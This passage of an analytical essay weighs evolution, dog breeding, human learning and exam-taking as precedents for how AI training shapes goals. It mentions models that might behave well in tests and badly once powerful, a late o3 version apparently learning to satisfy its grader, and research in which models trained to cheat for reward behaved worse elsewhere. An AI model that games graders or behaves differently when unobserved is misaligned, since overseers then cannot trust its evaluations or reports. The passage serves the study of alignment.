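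Defenders of the evolutionary analogy can reply that the danger comes from future systems, which might behave well in tests and badly once they have real power. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it doesn't justify using evolution as evidence instead, because a future AI will probably have more in common with current models than with an early human.

Pope went further and argued that once we know why something happened in evolution, and that the cause is absent from AI development, the precedent is no evidence about AI. Pope was mainly disputing the claim that AI abilities will suddenly outpace the process that produced them, as human abilities outpaced evolution. Pope estimated that a brain makes around 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Nearly all of the brain's learning was lost at death until culture let people pass some of it on,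 which made progress much faster. AI developers don't throw away learning on that scale, so they can't get a similar speedup by starting to keep it.

The principle is sound, but it counts against Pope when the same cause is present in both evolution and AI training. Proxy goals spread in nature because they correlate with success, and the same can happen in reinforcement learning. Evolution may therefore be a bad precedent for sudden jumps in ability but a somewhat better one for proxy goals.

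Other defenders reply that evolution was only an illustration of a general point about optimization: knowing that a system scores well doesn't tell us how it does so, or what it will do in other situations. Suppose an agent can face 20 situations with two possible actions in each, and training covers ten of them. Even if the agent does the right thing in those ten, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways it could behave in the other ten, and perhaps only one of them is what its developers want.

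This saves the argument, but evolution then adds little to it. We also can't work out how likely each possibility is by counting them. A model that learns to be polite in English may well be polite in French too, even though its training in English didn't rule out rudeness in French. To predict behaviour in the other ten situations, we need to know which kinds of behaviour the model's training method favours, and evolution, being a different method, may not favour the same ones.

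### Dogs, brains and exams

Other biological precedents are closer to AI training in some respects:

| Process | What sets the criterion | What changes | Does the learner know the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Survival and reproduction | Genes, over generations | Only people, and only recently |
| Selective breeding | The breeder's choices | Genes, over generations | No |
| Learning within a lifetime | Mostly inborn rewards | Connections in the brain, all the time | In part |
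| Reinforcement learning in AI | The developers' choices | Connections in the network, at each update | Often |

Dogs are a fairly encouraging precedent. People chose which dogs would breed, much as developers choose which behaviour to reward, and most breeds rarely attack people without provocation. The exceptions are largely breeds that people selected for aggression. Animals selected to get on with people in ordinary homes therefore seem mostly to do so, which is a fairly detailed description of the outcome.

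Dog breeding doesn't tell us what a dog would do with far greater abilities. A dog's affection for its owner is different from concern for human welfare, and a very powerful dog might replace its owner with someone more obliging. Breeders also have to wait for useful variations to appear, and they cannot write an idea such as "be a good companion" into the genome. Language models can represent such ideas, and training can connect the ideas to behaviour, though perhaps not reliably.

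Learning within a lifetime works more like AI training than evolution does, because brains and neural networks both make many small adjustments in response to prediction errors and rewards. Pope considers human learning more informative about AI than evolution is, but adds that this is a very low bar. Parents and teachers have much less control over a child's rewards than developers have over a model's, because bullying or cheating can feel good whatever the adults do.

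If a biological mechanism more closely resembles AI training, we might hope to predict a more specific outcome from it. Most people know that heroin would be intensely pleasurable, yet they don't want to take it. They have learned to care about friends, work and other things that brought rewards more than about the reward signal in their brains. If models learned in the same way, they would come to value the tasks they are rewarded for. The late version of o3 suggests that they may instead learn to try to satisfy the grader.

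Models can also generalize in ways that few people do. Højmark and colleagues cite research in which training models to cheat for reward made them behave worse in situations unlike their training. A child who learns to cheat at cards doesn't usually become malicious in general. So a similar learning mechanism makes some regularities more likely to carry over from people to models, but these may not be the ones we care about.

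Whether the learner knows about its grader may matter more for reward-seeking. Students know about theirs, and many study what they expect to be on the exam even when they know their teacher would like them to learn something else. If they hear that the exam has changed, they change what they study. This is much closer than contraception to what Højmark and colleagues measured, although exams have existed for only a tiny part of human history. But language models are also trained on a lot of text about students and exams, so they may have learned some of this behaviour by copying it.
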